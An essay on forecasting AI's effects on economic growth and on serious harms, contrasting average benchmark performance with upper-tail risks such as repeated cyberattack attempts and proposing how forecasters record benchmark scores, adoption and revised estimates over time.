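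Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts was between scenarios, and so due to disagreement about AI's capabilities. This suggests that better capability forecasts alone would resolve little of the uncertainty, but the share is low partly because economists expect capabilities to have modest effects. If the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and means 3.5% growth, and growth is otherwise 2.5%, uncertainty about AI adds a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. If the rapid scenario meant 15% growth, it would add 4.3 points. Someone who expects capabilities to raise growth a lot should therefore care much more about how quickly they improve.

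The 15% figure comes from a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026), which models several paths for AI from 2026 to 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The extreme scenario assumes how much work AI does, while the rapid scenario mainly describes what AI can do, so forecasters also have to predict adoption. This difference explains some of the gap between 15% and 3.5%.

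### Averages and extremes

Productivity forecasts depend on the mean effect of AI, because total output reflects how much AI helps the average worker across all her tasks. Forecasts of serious harm depend more on the upper tail (the most capable models and users, and the attempts that go unusually well), because one successful attack can matter more than many failed ones.

Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of ordinary office tasks and never breaks into a well-defended network, while another succeeds on 55% of the office tasks and breaks in on 2% of attempts. The first is more useful for most businesses, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with the second has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. GDPval could rank these models correctly for productivity while placing the more dangerous one lower.

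Extreme outcomes can also become more common while the average stays the same. If the severity of attacks follows a bell curve and only those at least three standard deviations above the mean cause a disaster, about 0.13% do. If the standard deviation grows by a fifth and the mean stays the same, the share above the same threshold rises to about 0.62%, more than four times as many. Real attacks probably don't follow a bell curve, but the same problem arises with other distributions. A benchmark that reports only average performance would not show this change.

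The conversion from score to effect also differs between office work and cyberattacks. An accountant who gets an unreliable answer has to check it, which uses up some of the time she saved. But an attacker often knows immediately whether a break-in worked and can try again if it didn't. Multiplying a cyber score by the usable share from office work would therefore underestimate the danger.

Tests with a fixed budget may underestimate it too. Epoch AI says it isn't clear whether AI could accomplish every task if it thought for long enough. In experiments, performance tends to rise at best with the logarithm of computing power, which makes some tasks impractical for now. But a task that costs too much this year could be affordable next year. Models that learned from repeated attempts could also exceed the abilities they showed in tests before release. So far, models have shown little or no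 such learning on an Epoch AI benchmark in which they repeatedly play a long board game.

A test of extreme ability can be equally misleading about productivity. A rise from 0% to 2% in a model's score on nearly impossible hacking problems may be very important to a government but make no difference to an office that needs its invoices checked.

### What to record now

Forecasters can't work out later how most benchmark scores translated into real-world results, because companies withdraw old models and people forget how much those models helped. Forecasters should therefore run the same two benchmarks, one older and one newer, on each generation of models with the same harness. They should also measure the same real-world outcome each time, such as whether clients would accept the models' work if they weren't told which work was AI's.

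| Field and date | Old exam | New work test | Passing work that clients accept | Usable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, January 2027 | 80% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Accounting, January 2028 | 88% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Video, January 2027 | 80% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Video, January 2028 | 88% | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The exam scores are identical in both fields, but the share of work passing the new test that is usable rises in accounting and falls in video. An average over the two fields would hide this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in accounting, we would need about 385 passing pieces of work at each date. With only 100, the difference could easily be luck, so it would be better to collect enough data on a few fields than too little on many.

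The record should have a separate column for adoption, showing the share of tasks people give to AI and the price they pay. Otherwise a fall in price could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. For forecasts of harm, the record should also include the best result from many attempts and what it cost, since neither can be worked out from the average.

Old estimates should stay in the record when forecasters revise them. When the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario in August, progress in uplift looked especially slow, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of initial uplift. Without the original figure, a reader couldn't distinguish that revision from a real slowdown. Recording probabilities also helps with later comparisons. The group could tell how badly November's news contradicted its model only because it had published a full range of possible dates and speeds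 in August.
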